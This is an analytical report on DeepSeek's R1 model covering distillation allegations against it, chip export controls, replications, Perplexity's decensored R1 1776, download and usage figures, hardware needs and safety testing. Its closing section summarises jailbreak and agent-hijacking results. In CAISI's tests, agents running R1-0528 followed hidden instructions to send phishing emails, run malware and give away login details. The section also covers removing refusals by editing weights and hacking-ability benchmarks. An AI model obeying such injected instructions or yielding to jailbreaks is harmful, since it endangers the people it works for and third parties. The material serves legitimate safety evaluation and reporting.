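OpenAI made its accusation public nine days after R1's release, telling the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". The best-known evidence was that DeepSeek's early models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were.

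CSIS considers this evidence of distillation "quite strong", but V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from answers by OpenAI's models on web pages in its training data, without anyone at DeepSeek having queried ChatGPT. The replies are good evidence that the training data contained OpenAI's text, but they don't establish how it got there.

OpenAI made more specific claims in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, which the committee quoted in its April 2025 report. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also wrote that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing.

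Outsiders cannot easily judge the resemblance because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning. Account records could support the other claims directly, but OpenAI has not published them. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the distillation took place, and said that unnamed leaders of American AI companies had "high confidence" that it did. OpenAI is in the best position to know how DeepSeek used its service, but it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

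The committee called the distillation "unlawful", which goes further than its evidence. OpenAI bans training rival models in its terms of use, which are a contract, not a law. CSIS quotes the law firm Fenwick as saying it "remains to be determined" whether the remedies for breaking such terms would protect a developer well enough.

During Nature's review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Gibney reported. This reply denies the most important allegation but does not address the claim that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders and filters.

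The paper names DeepSeek's own models for most of the jobs that OpenAI's could have done. V3 compared each pair of answers four times to produce the data for the network that scored helpfulness. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote test cases for the programming problems. But the paper attributes one step in rewriting R1's first examples only to "an LLM" (a large language model), and it describes part of the safety data only as "model-generated responses". The paper therefore does not rule out that the unnamed models were OpenAI's, though these gaps do not suggest that they were.

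The referees could not check the training data, because DeepSeek did not publish it. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Gibney he could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples. He thought DeepSeek probably had not needed them, because other laboratories had achieved good results with the same method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the company's rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in any publication.

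R1-Zero is the best evidence that R1's reasoning did not depend on OpenAI's models. It improved greatly at mathematics during reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. If DeepSeek has described the training accurately, copied reasoning cannot explain that improvement. V3's training text was also too old to include output from o1. OpenAI's earlier models may still have contributed to V3's general knowledge and style, but no one has measured how much.

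The allegations of 2026 are mostly about R1's successors. In February, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and using new methods to avoid detection, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made similar allegations. The official who spoke to Reuters about Blackwell chips said that DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Telegraph India says the official's remarks echoed the companies' allegations, so they may not be independent evidence.

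These claims may not all refer to the same practice. Reuters describes distillation as having an established model judge a newer model's answers, not as training the newer model on the established model's outputs. A developer that uses an American model as a judge still benefits, but probably less than one that copies the model's reasoning.

### Which controls R1 tested

The public evidence fits DeepSeek's claim that it trained R1 on H800s, which it could have bought legally. R1 was therefore mainly a test of the October 2022 rule, which the US government already considered inadequate when it revised the rule a year later. Government sources told CSIS that the officials who wrote the rule had expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. They had also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China, but Nvidia modified its existing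 ones instead. Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before the revision.

R1 is weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, which blocked new purchases but let companies keep the chips they already had. A developer that started in 2024 with no older chips would have been a better test. If DeepSeek did have 10,000 smuggled H100s, its research was also a test of enforcement, because those would have been half of its 20,000 fastest training chips, though the final runs were small enough not to need them.

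A stricter rule in 2022 might not have stopped DeepSeek either. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, working at 20% of their rated speed, could perform that many in about two months:

3.3 × 10^24 / (10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.20) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or 61 days

This comparison is rough because the A100 cannot do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. With A100s, the company would have needed a different design and had fewer chips free for experiments. Still, High-Flyer owned enough computing power for a run of this size before the US had any controls on AI chips.

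R1 depended on the coalition for almost all of its hardware and, to a smaller and unknown extent, for its training text. But by the time DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, the US could no longer withhold most of what the company needed. DeepSeek already had the chips, OpenAI's text was already on the web, and, according to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek recruited only in China. The US could still have cut off Nvidia's technical help, but it would first have had to single out DeepSeek, and the House Select Committee on China concedes that nothing in the public record at the time identified the company as a military contractor.

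## How others copied, adapted and used R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights, described its training method and allowed other developers to train on the model's outputs. Within about two months, one team had repeated the method without using the weights, another had trained a small model on R1's answers, and an American company had retrained R1 itself to remove Chinese censorship. The model's spread after that is harder to measure, because anyone can run downloaded weights without telling anybody.

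### Small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek made the first copies itself by distilling R1 into six models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. It fine-tuned them on its 800,000 samples but did not use reinforcement learning, which it expected would raise their scores substantially. The table compares them with R1 and with two leading American models of 2024 that do not write out long reasoning.

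| Model | AIME 2024, % correct | MATH-500, % correct | GPQA Diamond, % correct | LiveCodeBench, % correct | Codeforces, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
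| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

The 14-billion-parameter model has about a fiftieth of R1's parameters and came within about 10 points of it in competition mathematics. The smallest model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and LiveCodeBench. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Distillation seems to have passed on R1's way of working through mathematical problems much better than its knowledge.

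DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could improve a small model as much as distillation did. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 57.2%, and needed far less computing power. For a developer with limited hardware, R1's outputs were therefore more useful than the description of its training. However, none of the six distilled models matched R1 on any of the five tests, and DeepSeek thought that further advances might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

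The choice of base model mattered too. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning did little for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Both models' answers grew longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME hardly improved. The method began to work with a 32-billion-parameter model and two larger ones.

Another experiment complicates this finding. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had built for mathematics, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. A small model can apparently benefit from reinforcement learning if it has already been trained on enough mathematics. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. If DeepSeek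 reported the experiment accurately, it is further evidence that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without copying from OpenAI's reasoning models.

### Replications by other teams

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the R1-Zero method and published their code, data and weights. The team worked at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model DeepSeek used in its experiment, and collected about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics and logic. At each training step, the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 problems. A program gave each answer 1 point if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't.

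They simplified DeepSeek's recipe by dropping the reward for correct formatting and the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but they used the older and more demanding Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. After 1,100 training steps, they picked out about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts and trained on those for another 100 steps.

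Hu and colleagues' model beat the result DeepSeek reported for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but their steps were large. Their model wrote about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps. If DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, as it did for R1-Zero, its model wrote about 5.1 million over 10,000 steps. The comparison shows that the published method worked for another team, but not that the team cut the computation tenfold.

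Hu and colleagues relied on DeepSeek's paper but did not use R1's weights. They took some of their problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project that includes solutions written by R1. But their training program compared only final answers, so the model could not learn to imitate R1's reasoning.

An American team, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), got good results even more cheaply, and at first without R1. In *s1*, they looked for the simplest way to reproduce OpenAI's o1 results. They selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, paired each with a worked chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They then controlled how long the model reasoned. If it reached a set limit, the program cut the reasoning short and made it answer. If it was about to stop too early, the program added the word "Wait", and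 the model continued reasoning, sometimes correcting a mistake.

A rough calculation shows how little computing power such training takes. Suppose each example contains 10,000 tokens and the training program goes through the set five times. The same approximation that gave V3's training compute then gives:

6 × 32 billion × 50 million ≈ 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/300,000 of the computation used to train V3. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would finish in about seven hours, costing around $14 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Alibaba had already paid to train the Qwen model, which was the expensive part.

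Muennighoff and colleagues reported that their model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Making it reason for longer raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to two more correct answers.

The worked reasoning used to train the first version of s1 came from Google's Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, for which the team replaced it with reasoning from R1. The team therefore needed nothing from DeepSeek for the original s1, and needed only R1's outputs, not its weights, for s1.1. Even if DeepSeek had kept R1 private, a team could have trained a competent small reasoning model on the answers of an American hosted service. DeepSeek made this easier by showing R1's reasoning in full and allowing anyone to train on it.

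*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets s1's success as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in a model's weights before any special training. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have come from the Qwen model. If so, limits on reasoning data or methods would achieve little once strong base models are free to download.

### R1 without Chinese censorship

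Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the original model answered questions on topics censored in China with approved Communist Party messages. eWeek reported that the model also refused to answer some questions. Perplexity wanted to keep R1's reasoning but not these answers, so it identified sensitive topics and trained the model further on them. It called the result R1 1776, offered it through its own hosted service, Sonar, and published the weights.

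The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity says the retrained model is fully "uncensored" and performs as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The company designed the test and chose the topics, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison. The retraining very likely had some effect, though, because developers routinely use fine-tuning to change a model's answers on a limited set of subjects.

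The Chinese government could still require DeepSeek to censor its own app and API, and could influence how the company trains later models. It had no similar power over Perplexity, which worked outside China on a copy that DeepSeek could not recall. Releasing R1 put the model beyond the control of both the Chinese and US governments.

Perplexity needed R1's weights to make R1 1776. To produce it from the paper alone, Perplexity would first have had to train a base model like V3, and training a smaller model on R1's outputs would have lost some of the ability it wanted to keep. Others could then download and fine-tune R1 1776, and Perplexity had no more control over their copies than DeepSeek had over Perplexity's. By mid-November 2025, the model's Hugging Face page listed 11 models fine-tuned from it and 57,030 downloads in the previous month.

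### Hosting in the United States

Large American companies soon began offering R1. Microsoft added it to the model catalogue of its Azure cloud service on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release, and Amazon Web Services made it available a day later. The MIT licence allowed both to do this without a contract with DeepSeek.

A customer who uses R1 through an American host sends no data to DeepSeek and avoids the filters on DeepSeek's service. The host can refuse customers, and the US government can regulate the host. American hosting therefore restores some control over how R1 is used, but only for customers who choose it.

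Companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips could also host R1 for customers whom DeepSeek lacked the computing capacity to serve. In this way, the open release partly made up for the chip controls, although DeepSeek earned nothing from those customers.

### Downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

R1 quickly became one of the most downloaded open-weight models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model and excluded models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading some of these older models automatically. Among models created in the year to August 2025, R1 ranked first, with 2.8% of all downloads. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China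 had been ahead.

More than half of that year's downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international or online groups. Some of these groups mainly repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. One of them, the LM Studio community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen together. The ranking counts repackaged models under the repackager's name, so it understates how far the original developers' work had spread.

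*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models.

Most of that lead comes from Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total, while DeepSeek's had passed 128 million in January. Qwen leads by even more among derivatives, the models that others make by fine-tuning or adapting an existing one. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives came from Chinese models, and Qwen alone accounted for 69%. Lambert and Brand trace the start of this rise to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released four months before R1. R1 may have drawn attention to Chinese models in general, but download figures are not enough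 to separate that effect from the effect of the quality and variety of Alibaba's releases.

Scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which language models researchers used. In papers that used only one model family, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. Google's open-weight Gemma models appeared in only 1.9% of these papers.

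DeepSeek's strength is in very large models. It has 47% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's group of models with more than 250 billion parameters, and R1 is the most downloaded model in that group. These are the counts for R1 and its relatives on 23 May 2026, with a very small Qwen model for comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| R1-0528, an updated version from May 2025 | 671 billion | 8.8 million |
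| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 24.7 million |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 4.6 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 108 million |

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, including requests by automatic testing programs, which may fetch the same model many times. The 24.8 million downloads therefore do not mean that 24.8 million people have R1. Testing programs inflate the counts most for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face does not count downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

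Download counts with different scopes can differ widely. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open-weight models, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total. The newspaper cites the state news agency Xinhua but does not explain how the figure was calculated.

About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues, who included image and audio models, found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million. Most people who download open-weight models are therefore not getting anything close to a frontier model.

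### Traffic on OpenRouter

Records of actual use would be better evidence than downloads, but few companies publish them. The main public source is OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by many providers. It measures traffic in tokens, counting both the text customers send and the text models write.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Early in the study period, R1 and V3 together consistently handled over half of the tokens sent to open-weight models. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models handled 14.37 trillion tokens, compared with 5.59 trillion for Qwen and 3.96 trillion for Llama. Another 1.13 trillion went to models from TNG, a German company that had combined the weights of R1 and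 V3.

Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of OpenRouter traffic over that period. Their share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Models with private weights still handled about 70% of traffic. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek's early dominance faded as rivals released their own, and by late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter of the open-weight traffic.

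The Chinese share kept growing in 2026, exceeding 30% in every week from 8 February and at times reaching 46%, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's July article *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Price explains much of the growth. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less, and the chief executive of the start-up Lindy said the company had saved millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

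In the week ending 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. Two newer DeepSeek models held the top two places, and R1 was no longer among the leaders.

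OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter has no record of that traffic or of models people run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it overrepresents models that are hard to reach any other way. Yicai Global also warns that the ranking is not a measure of global market share.

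A token count also exaggerates the importance of reasoning models, because their intermediate steps count as output. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711. R1 solved more of the problems, 61.8% against 24.7%, but its token count would be about 12 times GPT-4o's for the same number of questions.

Token counts also do not show how valuable the work was. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight model use was for role-play and storytelling. The counts do not show whether a Chinese model ran on a server in China or in the United States either, which a government trying to restrict its use would need to know. The OpenRouter figures are good evidence that many developers will switch to cheap, capable Chinese models, but poor evidence of how much the world depends on them.

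### The hardware needed to run R1

Anyone can download R1, but running the full model takes expensive equipment. DeepSeek distributes most of R1's 671 billion parameters as 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each, so the model needs about 671 gigabytes of memory. A server has to keep all the parameters in memory because the model may use any of its experts to generate the next token.

AI servers usually contain eight chips. Whether R1 fits in one of them depends on the type of chip:

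| Eight chips of this type | Memory per chip | Total memory | Left over after loading R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H800 | 80 GB | 640 GB | none (31 GB too small) |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 768 GB | 97 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 457 GB |

A company with H100s or H800s therefore needs two servers to run R1. At the $2 per chip hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own H800s, renting their 16 chips would cost $32 an hour, which even a small business could afford. R1 fits on a single server of H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China when DeepSeek released the model. The export rules at the time thus restricted the chips best suited to training such a model but allowed sales of a chip with enough memory to run it.

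Users can reduce the memory further through quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, R1 takes about 336 GB and fits on five 80 GB chips, usually with some loss of accuracy. Retraining the full model, as Perplexity did to make R1 1776, is much more demanding than running it, and few individuals could have done it. Perplexity published R1 1776 in a 16-bit format, in which the weights alone take up 1,342 GB, and training needs additional memory for the adjustments to each parameter.

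Many more people can run the distilled models. With 4-bit parameters, the 32-billion-parameter version takes about 16 GB, which leaves some room on a high-end gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Before any loss from quantisation, this model scores about 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024 and 9 points below it on GPQA Diamond. At 8 bits, the 7-billion-parameter version needs about 7 GB and can run on many ordinary gaming computers. Export rules aimed at data-centre chips are unlikely to prevent this kind of use.

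Serving many people at once is a different problem. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory each time the model generates a token. Doing this for a single user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so a provider runs many conversations together and shares each read among them. But each conversation also needs its own memory for the numbers the model stores about earlier tokens.

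R1 has the same compressed storage as V3, with 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. If each number takes up two bytes, the memory for one answer of 8,793 tokens is:

576 × 61 × 2 bytes × 8,793 ≈ 0.62 GB

The 457 GB left over on a server with eight H200s could therefore hold about 740 such answers at once, and the 97 GB on an H20 server about 157. These are upper limits, because other data also takes up memory and a full server may write too slowly for its users. If a million people were waiting for long answers at once, a provider would need at least 1,350 H200 servers, or nearly 11,000 chips. Shorter answers would require fewer servers, but the number needed would still grow with the number of users.

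Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses R1 but cannot stop it from having the model. A government laboratory with one or two suitable servers could run R1 for its own staff. Offering it to a whole population would take thousands of chips, or access to a foreign host that has them.

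## Safety tests of the released weights

Developers protect a hosted model in two ways. They train it to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Refusal training changes the weights, so a company that runs R1 on its own servers gets the refusals DeepSeek trained into it, but not the filtering software on DeepSeek's servers.

DeepSeek's filter, which it calls a risk control system, compares the user's message with a list of keywords after each exchange. If it finds a match, it sends V3 the message, R1's answer and 11 safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer. Most of the standards concern subjects such as weapons, hacking, self-harm and false medical advice, but one requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, so the filter could also enforce Chinese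 censorship.

DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar filter, and it published the instructions it gives V3. But the MIT licence does not require a filter, and a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one.

### DeepSeek's own tests

The later version of the R1 paper includes a safety report that gives results for R1 with and without the filter. DeepSeek took some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so it did at least part of this work after the release.

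For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in more than 95% of the cases they checked. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions randomly combined with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

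| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks (%) | Refusals, direct questions (%) | Refusals, with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
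| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers three times as often to direct questions and 20 times as often to jailbroken requests. Almost all refusals of jailbroken requests came from the filter.

DeepSeek rates the safety of R1's weights alone as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run, so the table compares R1 without filters to complete American services. That is the right comparison for someone choosing between a downloaded R1 and an American service, but a poor guide to how well each company trained its model.

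The missing filter partly explains R1's high rate, but something in R1's later training probably also made it easier to jailbreak. V3 has the same base network, and without a filter it gave unsafe answers to just 36.4% of the jailbroken questions. DeepSeek did not test which part of the training was responsible. R1's reinforcement learning rewarded safe answers only in the last 400 steps.

Without the filter, R1 also did badly on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It responded safely to 35.0% of them, compared with 89.3% with the filter on and 84.0% for o1. DeepSeek traced R1's weakness to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for copyrighted song lyrics. A model can therefore score poorly on HarmBench because of failures much less serious than helping with a weapon.

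In the same paper, DeepSeek warned that fine-tuning could weaken a public model's built-in protections. Perplexity had already fine-tuned R1 to create R1 1776, which answers politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek did not report how much fine-tuning would weaken R1's other refusals, so its safety figures apply only to the weights as downloaded.

### Outside tests in 2025

The best-known outside test appeared on 31 January 2025. Researchers at the American networking and security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used an automated program to search for a jailbreak for each. The program succeeded against R1 on all 50.

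The same program succeeded on 96% of the requests with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, the technology site Futurism reported. The rate was 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the trade publication Capacity, and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to Fortune (2025). R1 and Llama differ by only two of the 50 requests, which could easily be chance, but R1 and o1-preview differ by 37, far too many for chance to explain.

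Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safety. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with V3 gives this idea some support, but Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, was almost as easy to jailbreak. Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems, and it recommended in its article that companies use such products. Cisco also did not say whether it had tested the downloaded weights or a hosted service. As SecurityWeek notes, HarmBench includes copyright violations, so some of the 50 requests may have been fairly harmless.

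In September 2025, the US government published its own test, run by its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filter played no part.

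NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better. The summary gives only a combined figure for the American models, so it does not show how well gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among them, resisted jailbreaks.

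CAISI also tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. On average, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Unlike jailbreaks, which help people who want to misuse the model, this weakness mainly endangers people who use it for ordinary work.

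CAISI said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported. The centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, still reported unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions. The two tests used different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both show that R1's weights offer little protection against jailbreaks.

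### Willingness to answer and ability to help

A model may answer a dangerous question with information that is wrong, incomplete or easy to find elsewhere. To show that R1 made people more capable of causing harm, which researchers call uplift, a study would have to compare people using R1 with people using only other tools, such as a search engine. The tests by DeepSeek, Cisco and CAISI did not make this comparison, and their jailbreak results show only how often R1 would answer.

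DeepSeek warned that a jailbroken R1 might produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning would make such plans more practical, but it published no measurements of this. R1's results on graduate-level science questions show that it knows a good deal of biology and chemistry, but such questions do not test whether a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

Testers can measure ability more directly in cybersecurity, by giving a model a computer system to break into. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time. An American model would therefore have been more capable in an attacker's hands, but R1 refused less and could run beyond any provider's control.

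Some evidence of real misuse exists, but it concerns DeepSeek's models in general, not R1 specifically. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The report shows that attackers used the model, but not that the attacks would have failed or been slower without it.

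### What tests found for newer Chinese models

By 2026, much more capable open-weight models had replaced R1. CAISI measured their hacking ability with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score is the percentage of possible steps it completes. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, for Kimi K3, from a later CAISI page.

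| Model | Developer | Weights | ExploitBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | open | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | open | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | private | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | private | 40.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | private, selected organisations only | 57.2 |

CAISI ran these ability tests on versions of the American models without their service filters. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have filters, so an ordinary customer could not use all the ability shown in the table.

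GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, came closer to the American models. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself and counted only complete attacks, GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos produced 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference could be chance. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

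Some newer models refuse more than R1 did, but only certain kinds of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But it refused none of the 10 tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive operations in tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, TechInformed reported. Moonshot published the model's weights afterwards.

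In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so its test, like those of R1, provides little evidence about uplift.

DeepSeek's own models remained easy to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that a jailbreak already public for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the newer V4-Pro. A company that hosts a model can block a known jailbreak for all its customers at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can fix it only in its next release.

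A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may stop if someone alters its weights. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After Anthropic modified the weights to remove the refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6%. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in this result. But CAISI also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and it treats its own figures as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse such a model.

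Outsiders had to do much of this testing because Chinese developers publish few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies by mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, nine of which had results available by launch. The article gives no comparable figure for American companies. DeepSeek's detailed report on R1 was unusual among Chinese developers, although it came months after the release.

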